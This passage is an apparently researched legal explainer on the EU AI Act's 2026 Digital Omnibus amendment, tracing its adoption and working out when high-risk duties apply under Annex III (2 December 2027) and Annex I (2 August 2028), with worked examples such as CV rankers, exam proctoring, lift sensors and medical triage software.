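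Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, reacted angrily to the breakdown, saying that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared faced chaos. Her point about European companies is easier to follow than the one about Big Tech, since large technology companies would also have had to meet the old deadline if the talks had failed for good. Caroli feared that the breakdown could sink the Omnibus and undermine the work on standards. DIGITALEUROPE's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, welcomed the extra time and said that the democratic process was working as it should.

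According to The Next Web (2026), the change still needed a political agreement, a vote in the Parliament, the Council's approval and publication in the Official Journal, all within weeks. Cyprus, which chaired the Council, also wanted to finish before it handed over to Ireland at the end of June.

### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators met again the following week and reached a deal early on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). They moved machinery mostly under its own product law and left the other products in Section A. Arba Kokalari, who led the Parliament's work alongside McNamara, told Eunews (2026) that the Parliament had wanted to exempt twelve sectors and that she was disappointed with the member states.

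The Council gave up much less than the Parliament on the main dispute. One reason may be that, without a deal, the original Act would have continued to apply to all twelve sectors, which was close to what the Council wanted. Both sides needed the delay for Annex III systems, but only the Parliament needed a deal to get its changes for industry.

Eunews reports that the Council accepted the Parliament's other simplification measures in full. That fits the final law's provisions on safety components and staff training, which are close to the Parliament's position. But the two sides compromised on at least one date, the deadline for systems already on the market to label AI-generated content. The Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, the Council wanted 2 February 2027, and they agreed on 2 December 2026.

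The deadline clearly helped produce the deal. Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, writes that it put significant pressure on the negotiators. Politicians were proud of the speed. Kokalari said that politics could move as quickly as technology, and the European Commission noted in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that the proposal was only five months old. Roccia, less impressed, said that the EU had rushed to pass the AI Act in 2024 and was now rushing to amend it, and she wondered what the Act would have looked like if legislators had taken more time at the start.

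The deal came just in time, because it took another 81 days to become law. At that pace, a deal reached after 13 May would have missed the deadline, although the institutions could probably have sped up the signature and publication if needed. A deal in late May would have met Soares's estimate of "before June" but could still have come too late.

### The formal votes

After 7 May, the remaining steps were mostly routine. The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, as Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reported. Lawyers and translators still had to revise the text, which EU law requires in all official languages. The European Parliament said in its press release on the deal that both institutions intended to adopt the law before 2 August.

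The Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support had fallen from 89% of participating members in March to 65%, but the law was never in danger, because almost all of the lost votes became abstentions and only twelve more members voted against it. During the debate, Kokalari told entrepreneurs that the Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the Parliament's press release. McNamara described the aim as legal certainty, which is more accurate because the Omnibus paused only part of the Act, and most of the rest was still due to start on 2 August.

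The Council adopted the law on 29 June, the day before Cyprus's Council presidency ended. The Council said in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the legislators had treated the new dates "with utmost priority" because the old date was so close.

The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, which is the date in its official title and the one to use when citing it. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, which must be a mistake, since the Parliament did not vote until 16 June.

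### Three days instead of twenty

The Official Journal published the Omnibus on Friday, 24 July. Under Article 297 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it specifies none, on the twentieth day after publication. The AI Act followed the twenty-day rule in 2024. Under that rule, the Omnibus would have entered into force on 13 August.

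The high-risk duties would then have applied for eleven days, from 2 to 12 August, before the new dates took effect. A company launching a CV-sorting system on 3 August would have faced every problem described above, even though both institutions had adopted the delay five weeks earlier and it had been published in the Official Journal.

The legislators avoided this by making the Omnibus enter into force on the third day after publication. In recital 46, they call this "a matter of urgency", citing the need for legal certainty and the "imminent general application" of the AI Act. The clause also gave the Official Journal until 30 July to publish the text. With the usual twenty days, the deadline would have been 13 July, five days after the signature.

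The EU had previously left itself even less time. In December 2024, it postponed its law against products linked to deforestation with an amendment that also entered into force on the third day after publication. That was four days before the original rules would have applied.

The Omnibus entered into force on Monday, 27 July, and its new dates replaced the old ones in Article 113. The general date of 2 August did not change, so most of the Act's other rules began to apply that Sunday. The company was launching its CV sorter the next morning, but the high-risk duties could not apply to it until 2 December 2027.

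## Finding the date for a system used in a listed area (Annex III): 2 December 2027

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for any system that its provider sells for a use listed in Annex III, unless the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. This new date is the same for every listed use, so the harder task is to work out whether a system meets these conditions.

The most detailed help with these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission had promised a final version by the end of 2026, and in September it was still referring companies to the draft in its online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.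 The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems*, advises businesses to use the draft as a guide in the meantime. That is sensible, although a few of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with the Act.

### What the provider sells the system for

The Act covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce a prediction, a recommendation or some other output. A spreadsheet that adds up exam marks with a fixed formula does not do this, so the Act sets no date for it.

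An AI system's classification depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as it appears in the instructions, the sales material, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before the first sale.

A provider cannot avoid the rules just by forbidding a listed use in its terms of service. If the terms forbid using its software for recruitment, but its website shows a personnel manager ranking applicants with it, the European Commission would count recruitment as an intended purpose. This is because a provider has to describe the limits on use clearly and consistently in all its materials.

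The Commission goes further with general-purpose systems, such as chatbots. It would treat one as high-risk if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 25, under which an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can become its provider because the change makes the chatbot high-risk. If the chatbot were already high-risk because its maker had not ruled out recruitment, the employer would not have changed its classification. A court might therefore reject the Commission's reading. Providers can easily avoid the dispute by ruling out high-risk uses everywhere they describe the product.

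Leaving the final decision to a person does not change the system's purpose either. Software that ranks applicants still has that purpose even if a recruiter can ignore the ranking. Human oversight is one of the duties the Act imposes on high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt a system from those duties.

### The eight areas

Annex III names eight areas and lists one or more specific uses under each. To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must be for one of those uses, not just used in the area. There are 25 uses, counting each lettered point as one and critical infrastructure, which has no lettered points, as one. The full wording is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

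| Area | Listed uses | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Serving as a safety component in the electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | 4 | Deciding who gets into a university |
| Employment | 2 | Filtering job applications |
| Essential private and public services | 4 | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
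| Law enforcement | 5 | Evaluating how reliable a piece of evidence is |
| Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Helping officials examine visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Helping a judge research and interpret the law |

The new date covers all eight areas, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for every system that is high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III. Announcements of the May deal often named only some of these areas. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, for instance, gives the new date for areas "including" biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and migration, but doesn't mention essential services, law enforcement or justice. A bank that read only this might wrongly think that its credit-scoring software had kept the old date of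 August 2026.

The list does not make any of these uses lawful. Police still need a legal basis in EU or national law to use a listed system, and the Act's bans take precedence over the list. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Systems that fall under this exception are high-risk, and their date is 2 December 2027.

### Borderline uses

Annex III lists remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with her passport photo is therefore excluded. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, the European Commission considers it remote biometric identification.

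Emotion recognition is high-risk only if it uses biometric data. The list therefore includes software that infers someone's mood from their typing rhythm, but not from the words they type. The Commission also includes smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate, which heise online expects to cause debate among makers of wearables (*Brussels Orders Algorithms*).

In education, the European Commission distinguishes between marking that counts towards a student's results and feedback that helps a student learn. A pronunciation app whose feedback only the student sees is not high-risk, but a learning assistant that reports on each unit is high-risk if the teacher uses the reports to decide end-of-year grades. The same product could therefore be high-risk or not, depending on what its provider tells schools to do with the reports.

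The Commission extends the employment area beyond employers to online platforms that rank self-employed people, such as those who do odd jobs, for consumers who want to hire one. These rankings affect who gets work. The area also includes targeted job advertisements. An advertiser can avoid the high-risk category by choosing where an advertisement appears rather than who sees it, for instance by placing a vacancy for nurses on a nursing website.

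Software that allocates work after hiring is high-risk if it does so according to workers' behaviour, for example by holding back delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs. Giving each delivery to the nearest courier generally doesn't make software high-risk.

Annex III lists credit scoring only when it concerns people, so software that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk. The European Commission would also exclude checks on an owner's personal creditworthiness to back a loan to the company, since the company is the main beneficiary. This seems too generous to banks. Annex III covers evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons, whoever receives the money, and the bank is evaluating the owner. A lender that relied on the Commission's reading would be taking a risk.

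In the law enforcement area, whether a system is high-risk often depends on who its user is acting for. An accounting firm acts on its own behalf when it carries out legally required checks for money laundering, so its software is not high-risk under this area. If the police delegated part of an investigation to the firm, any software it used in that work for a listed purpose would be high-risk.

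### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a listed system that meets one of four conditions:

- **(a) It performs a narrow procedural task.** One example is sorting school applications by the year group the child is applying for. Labelling documents as more or less useful goes too far, because that is a judgement about their content.
- **(b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.** A tool may check a teacher's finished exam paper for ambiguous wording. It may not propose a substantially different result.
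- **(c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them.** Software may point out that a teacher has suddenly begun to mark more harshly. A person must then review the case properly before any grade changes.
- **(d) It prepares for an assessment.** A tool may show a benefits official the relevant legal provisions. It may not recommend whether to grant the benefit.

The European Commission says that meeting one condition is enough for a system to be exempt, and that providers need not separately assess whether any risk remains. But it also wants them to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the general principle that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In practice, providers therefore still have to consider the system's influence.

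A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into harmless parts. For example, one AI agent might extract skills from CVs, a second compare them with the job description and a third draft the invitations to interview. The first might qualify for the exemption on its own, but the Commission would assess all three together, and in combination they select applicants.

### Why profiling rules out the exemption

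Under the last part of Article 6(3), a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Systems that profile people can't be exempt because profiling is itself a judgement about a person, and the exemption is for systems that stay out of such judgements.

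Profiling does not make a system high-risk if the system's use is not listed in Annex III. For example, an online shop profiles its customers when it predicts what they will buy, but Annex III does not list shopping.

The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The tool could be exempt under condition (c), but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A similar tool that uses only anonymised records of past decisions can be exempt.

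It is less clear how much evaluation makes something profiling. The Commission accepts that grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. Yet one of its examples of profiling is software that assigns children to schools based on their home address, the places available and where their siblings go, which looks more like logistics than a judgement of the children. Providers of such software should assume they cannot use the exemption unless the final guidelines change this example.

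### What exempt providers still have to do

The provider of an exempt system does not have the high-risk duties, but it has two others. Before selling the system, it must document why the exemption applies. The European Commission expects this document to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the use is on the list, which condition for exemption the system meets, and why the system does not profile anyone. An authority can ask for the document at any time.

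The provider must also register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but the European Parliament and Council kept it and only shortened the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system.

In practice, both duties will start on 2 December 2027, because a provider cannot claim an exemption from a classification that does not apply yet.

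### Software that ranks job applicants

A company sells employers a program that scores CVs against a job description and suggests the five best candidates. Annex III covers this use because it lists analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. None of the four conditions for exemption applies, because ranking candidates is a substantive part of the hiring decision. Even if one did, the exemption would not apply, because scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling. The company and the employers that use the program must comply from 2 December 2027, subject to the grace period for systems already on the market by then.

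According to the European Commission, software that ranks vacancies for a job seeker and shows the result only to her is outside Annex III. If caseworkers at an employment agency use similar software to decide which vacancies to show her, it is high-risk and the 2 December 2027 date applies.

### A tool that only reformats CVs

A second company sells a tool that extracts the education and work history from each CV and puts them into a standard layout. Because employers use the tool to process applications, the company should assume that this use is on the list and check whether the exemption applies. The European Commission considers almost the same tool exempt, one that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph for preparatory tasks. The slip hardly matters, because meeting either condition is enough. The tool handles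 personal data but does not evaluate anyone, so it does not profile them.

The high-risk duties therefore never apply to this tool. If the company first sells it on or after 2 December 2027, it must document its assessment and register the tool beforehand.

A small update could make the tool high-risk. The Commission considers a tool high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and receive a shortlist of matching people. A search box in the CV database comes close to that. The company would be safest if the search only found the words recruiters typed and didn't rank people by how well they fit the job. If the company added a "best match" button, the tool would need to meet all the high-risk requirements.

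### A system that flags cheating in exams

A third company sells universities a program that watches students through their webcams during online exams and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. Annex III lists monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests, and the European Commission names this kind of program as an example. The program evaluates how individual students behave, which is profiling, so the company cannot use the exemption and the date is 2 December 2027.

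If the program also inferred from students' faces that they were nervous, that feature would fall under the ban on emotion recognition in education, which already applies. The ban has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and catching cheats is neither, so the company would have to remove the feature now.

Software that checks homework for plagiarism is not high-risk under this point, because students do homework without supervision and the check comes after they hand it in. The Act therefore sets no high-risk date for it.

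The Commission's treatment of a related case is doubtful. In its example, a human supervisor notices a student looking away from the screen and asks an AI system to confirm the suspicion of cheating. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves a human activity that is already complete. But the supervisor has only begun to investigate, and the system evaluates the behaviour of an identifiable student, which is profiling by the Commission's own definition. A provider should not rely on this example, at least until the final guidelines confirm it.

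### How misclassification happens

Some providers will misclassify a system on purpose, but it is also easy to do by accident. A sales team may advertise a use that the lawyers have excluded, or a developer may add a feature without anyone reviewing the classification. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that writes job descriptions. The tool is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but it becomes high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself or compares CVs with the description it has written. Other providers will mistakenly assume that their system is not high-risk because a person makes the final decision.

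Under Article 80, an authority that suspects a provider has misclassified a system can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine if it does not comply in time, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. National authorities are responsible for most systems, but the AI Office is responsible when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on.

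The authority has to notice the problem first. It can look in the EU database, where a product registered as a "narrow procedural task" but advertised as finding the best candidates would stand out. Customers may notice too, and the Commission encourages them to check the database before they buy. But the Omnibus shortened the registration form, so the database doesn't show a provider's reasons, and an authority has to request the full assessment to see them. A provider that wrongly believes its use is not on the list registers nothing, so checking the database won't reveal its mistake.

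Complaints are the other main source. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the authority, but a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her. The duty to tell her applies only to high-risk systems, so an employer that relies on a wrong classification probably won't tell her.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights may see a pattern that no single applicant can. Under the original Article 77, they could ask a company directly for the documents it keeps under the AI Act. The Omnibus sends these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, counts Article 77 among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates. The extra step will probably slow some investigations, but it also alerts the authority that can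 order the provider to comply. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

### What starts for deployers on the same day

The duties of employers, schools, banks and other deployers also begin on 2 December 2027. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control its input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. If they see that the system may be dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. They must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

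Some duties apply only to public bodies. Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems and may not use one that its provider has failed to register. Police who use remote biometric identification to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours.

Article 27 also requires certain deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. A public university that buys the exam program must complete one, as must a bank that scores borrowers. A private employer that buys the ranking software needs one only if it provides a public service. Critical infrastructure is exempt, so a city that uses AI to keep its road traffic safe needs no assessment.

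The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the AI Office has to provide.

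EDRi welcomes that this assessment survives but worries that deployers' new right to reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment could narrow it to data protection. The new wording limits this risk somewhat by allowing reuse only where the older document already meets a requirement of Article 27. For example, if the university's data protection assessment covers who can watch the webcam recordings and when the university deletes them, the university would still have to examine whether the program is more likely to flag students with a disability that affects how they move or where they look.

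## Finding the date for AI in a regulated product (Annex I): 2 August 2028

Manufacturers of medical devices, lifts, toys and several other products must comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 if the AI in their product meets the two conditions of Article 6(1). The date has a different effect for makers of cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery, because the AI Act's requirements apply to them only through their own product laws.

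### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

An AI system meets the first condition if it is a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I, or if its provider intends it to be a safety component of such a product. It meets the second if that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment before sale. A system that meets only one condition is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

Annex I lists laws rather than products, so a manufacturer first has to find out which law covers its product. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission explains that both consumer and professional products can qualify, whether the AI is built in or supplied separately, for example as a software update or a remote service.

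AI counts as a product in its own right if a company sells it separately, it has its own intended purpose, and one of the listed laws regulates it directly. Medical software is the most common example. Other AI can be high-risk under Article 6(1) only as a safety component.

### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if a malfunction would endanger people or property.

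In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added the explanation of a safety function and Article 6(1a). Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), however, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety always counts as a safety component.

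The European Commission's example of a gas boiler illustrates both rules. An AI system that makes the boiler burn gas more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. An AI system that learns when the family is at home and heats the house accordingly is not a safety component, because at worst the family would be cold or have a higher bill.

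The Commission wants more than a theoretical possibility of danger, but it counts slow responses and a gradual loss of accuracy as failures, as well as wrong outputs. It also counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. A toy that only recommends music is therefore not high-risk, but a doll with a chatbot might be, even if it could never physically injure a child.

The new definition probably excludes fewer systems than manufacturers hoped. The wording of the failure test is unchanged from the original Act, and a function that only adds convenience and endangers nobody was already hard to call a safety component. Manufacturers mainly gain certainty, because they can now cite the text of the law when an authority suggests that every AI feature in a lift must be a safety component.

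Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". A manufacturer could therefore argue that Article 6(1a) excludes an energy-saving feature that could flood an empty house but never hurt anyone. A court would more likely read Articles 3(14) and 6(1b) together and include the feature.

### When a product needs an outside check

EU product laws offer several standard assessment procedures, called modules. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Most of the others involve a notified body. If the manufacturer may always assess a product alone, the product does not meet the second condition, so no AI inside it is high-risk under Article 6(1).

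Some laws, including those on toys and machinery, allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. The European Commission treats such a product as meeting the second condition, "required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment", even if the manufacturer follows the standards and never uses a notified body. This reading is surprising, because that manufacturer can legally sell the product without a third-party assessment.

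However, the Omnibus supports the Commission. Under Article 43(3), manufacturers now need not choose an outside check "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system" as a safety component. This provision would have no purpose if products that manufacturers assess themselves could never contain high-risk AI.

The manufacturer keeps the option to assess its own product only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A toymaker that has followed every toy standard but has no complete set of AI standards or specifications to follow must therefore pay for an outside assessment.

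Under Article 6(1c), also new, outside checks unrelated to health and safety do not count towards the second condition. Almost any appliance with a wireless connection falls under the EU's radio equipment law, which can require a notified body to check for interference. Without this rule, a product might have met the second condition merely because it had Wi-Fi.

### Section A and Section B

If an AI system meets both conditions, its date depends on which section of Annex I lists the product law. The online copy of *Annex I* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website shows the amended list and marks the deleted entry for machinery.

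Section A now lists eleven laws, which cover toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, which test samples such as blood. The AI Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in these products from 2 August 2028. Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product law, so the manufacturer does not go through a separate AI assessment.

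Section B lists nine laws, which cover road vehicles, tractors, ships' equipment, railways, civil aviation and now machinery. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from most of the AI Act, including Articles 8 to 27 and the fines in Article 99. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes more detailed rules under each product law.

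A carmaker's lane-keeping assistant therefore formally becomes high-risk on 2 August 2028, but this classification imposes no duties on the carmaker. Those will come from vehicle law, and the AI Act sets no deadline for them. In recital 27 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council write only that the product laws will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

Under the original Act, the Commission had to consider the AI requirements when it used certain powers in the civil aviation law. The Omnibus fills a gap by extending this duty to seven more articles of that law, again without setting a date.

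### The machinery compromise

The Parliament and the Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B, but on different terms from cars and aircraft.

The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, through delegated acts. These are laws that the Commission adopts under a power given to it by the Parliament and the Council, either of which can block them. The requirements will go into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which is separate from Annex III of the AI Act.

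The delegated acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as its rules on quality management (Article 17), logs (Article 19), monitoring after the sale (Article 72) and reports of serious incidents (Article 73). They must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act, and must apply by 2 August 2028. For cars and aircraft, the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, and it has no deadline for doing so.

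The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, but the Commission could make them apply earlier, so a machinery manufacturer will have to check the delegated act for the actual date. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the act and can extend this by another two, so the Commission has to adopt it by the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. Manufacturers will need the text well before that if they are to redesign anything.

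Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act. A robot maker that follows them is presumed to meet the new machinery requirements as well. This is sensible, since the requirements should be nearly the same, and it lets manufacturers begin work before the Commission has written anything.

The compromise gives industry one set of rules, but the deadline prevents the gap that Laura Caroli feared for toys only if the Commission meets it. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the duties would have started on 2 August 2028 whether or not anyone had prepared for them. In Section B, they don't start until the Commission has acted, and the Omnibus has no fallback if the Commission is late.

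Workers also lose some protection, because the delegated acts do not have to include the employer's duties in Article 26, such as telling workers about a high-risk system. Workplace safety laws still apply in a factory, but the AI Act's duties for employers will not cover AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine.

### The power to limit overlapping duties

Article 2(13) of the AI Act, under the Omnibus, gives the Commission a separate power from the one for machinery, covering products that remain in Section A. The Commission can limit a particular AI Act duty for these products if their product law already protects people at least as well as that duty does, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

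| | Machinery | Overlapping duties |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation | Article 2(13) of the AI Act |
| Products | Machinery, in Section B | Products in Section A |
| Effect | Adds AI requirements to machinery law | Reduces duties under the AI Act |
| Deadline | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | Commission must adopt by 2 August 2027 |
| If the Commission is late | Manufacturers do not yet have the new requirements | Manufacturers have the AI Act's duties in full |

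The delegated act has to name the systems, the duties and the conditions, so a manufacturer cannot decide for itself that a duty is redundant. Only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited, so a hospital's duties as a deployer under Article 26 will stay as they are.

Risk management for medical devices is an obvious candidate. Manufacturers already have to identify hazards, reduce them and watch for new ones after the sale, which is much of what Article 9 requires. Article 10 is a harder case, because proving that a device works, as manufacturers must, is not quite the same as checking whether its training data leaves out groups of patients.

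The relief may arrive late even if the Commission meets its deadline. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to these acts and can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on 2 August 2027 might therefore enter into force only in February 2028, six months before the duties apply. By then, a careful manufacturer will already have done most of the work that the act makes unnecessary.

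### The revision of medical device law

Medical devices may leave Section A too. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's two device regulations because an evaluation had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, European Parliament research service, 2026). The proposal would also move both regulations to Section B, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

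According to *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, AI requirements would then reach manufacturers through the general safety requirements in the device regulations, which the Commission would update to take account of the AI Act. Common specifications would also play a larger part.

The Parliament had tried and failed to make the same move through the Omnibus. After the deal, MedTech Europe, the industry's association, wrote that the device revision was now "the critical vehicle" for its concerns. Its earlier article, *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, gave the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Device law already requires the manufacturer to prove that such software is clinically valid and to monitor it after the sale, and the association argued that a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful check.

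This argument is weaker than it sounds because the notified body examines the AI requirements as part of its ordinary assessment of the device, and the AI Act does not require a separate one. The manufacturer must still meet and document additional requirements, but Article 2(13) is meant to remove those that add nothing.

Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, raised the opposite concern in *Medical AI at Risk* (March 2026). It warned that devices in Section B would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. The paper addressed the Parliament's amendments to the Omnibus, but the same objection applies to the device revision. Whether the objection is right depends on what the Commission writes into device law and when. A binding deadline like the one for machinery would resolve much of the concern.

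The Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exceptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is hardly neutral, but the warning suggests that the move to Section B is still in the text.

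The revision is not yet law. In June 2026 the Council of the EU reported that the Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a text. They could finish before August 2028, but manufacturers of medical devices cannot rely on that. Their products remain in Section A for now, so they should plan for 2 August 2028.

### Software that reads medical scans

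A company sells hospitals a program that marks possible tumours on CT scans. The program is itself a medical device because it is meant to help diagnose disease, and device law generally requires a notified body to check such software. The program therefore meets both conditions and belongs to Section A, so the date for both the company and the hospitals is 2 August 2028.

The new exclusions for user assistance and convenience do not help the company, even if it argues that the program only assists the radiologist who makes the diagnosis. Article 6(1a) concerns safety components, and this program is the whole product.

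If the revision of device law moved devices to Section B, the company would find its AI requirements and their date in device law. If the revision also allowed the manufacturer to assess this type of software without a third party, the program would no longer meet the second condition and would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1).

### A sensor in a lift door

A lift has a camera with an AI system that stops the doors from closing when it recognises a person or a dog's lead between them. The system has a safety function because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Lifts are in Section A, and EU law requires a notified body to be involved in their assessment, so the date is 2 August 2028.

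The manufacturer could not avoid this by advertising the system as a way to save time. The European Commission uses almost the same example, an AI system that times the doors and detects obstacles for efficiency, which would still be a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone.

Another AI system in the same building decides which of four lifts should answer each call. If it fails, people wait longer or end up on the wrong floor. It is not a safety component, so the high-risk deadline does not apply to it, even though it runs on the same equipment.

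Under Article 25, the lift manufacturer has the provider's duties if it sells the camera as part of the lift under its own name, even if another company made the camera. It will need technical information from the camera company, and Article 25 requires the two companies to cover this in a written agreement.

### A factory robot

The European Commission gives an example of a safety function in which a robot arm works behind a light barrier, and an AI vision system monitors the area and stops the arm when a person comes too close. The vision system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if the robot is also a machine that needs an outside check, or can avoid one only by applying harmonised standards.

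Without the Omnibus, the manufacturer would have had to meet Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act directly. Now it must meet the requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These will apply from the date set in that act, which will be no later than 2 August 2028 if the Commission keeps its deadline. The manufacturer can prepare by following the AI Act's requirements, since the machinery requirements have to reflect them.

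If the robot also has a wireless connection, it is radio equipment, which is still in Section A. Article 6(1c) should prevent the AI Act's duties from returning for that reason, because an outside check that concerns only radio interference no longer counts.

Predictive maintenance can also be a safety function. The Commission would treat an AI system that warns that a part is wearing out as a safety component if the part could break and hit someone, but not if the wear would only slow down production.

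### A system that falls under both annexes

A hospital's emergency department uses software that ranks arriving patients by how urgently they need treatment. The software is a medical device that must be assessed by a third party, so it is high-risk under Article 6(1), with a date of 2 August 2028. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage systems under essential services, so the software is also high-risk under Article 6(2), with a date of 2 December 2027. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because the software profiles patients by evaluating their health.

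The legislators dealt with part of this overlap. Under Recital 18 of the Omnibus and the new last paragraph of Article 43(3), the provider is to follow the assessment procedure in the product law. The maker of the triage software therefore goes to a notified body under device law.

Article 113 does not make clear which date applies to the triage software. It gives one date for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2) and another for those under Article 6(1), and the software fits both descriptions. Published summaries don't settle it either. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's briefing, gives August 2028 for "most" medical devices with AI. Instituto Pedro Nunes' *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that the Annex III date may cover some medical devices. It discusses the Parliament's March 2026 version, which has the same two dates.

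The manufacturer can argue that software assessed under device law should also follow the later timetable for devices. Otherwise the manufacturer would need a notified body to check the AI requirements eight months before other device makers do. Any relief under Article 2(13) might also come too late, since an act adopted at the deadline could enter into force two months after December 2027.

The argument for the earlier date is stronger. Article 113 applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), with no exception for those that are also medical devices. The legislators noticed the overlap and wrote a rule for the assessment procedure, but they didn't write one for the date, which they could have done in the same sentence. Until the Commission or a court says otherwise, the manufacturer should work towards 2 December 2027.

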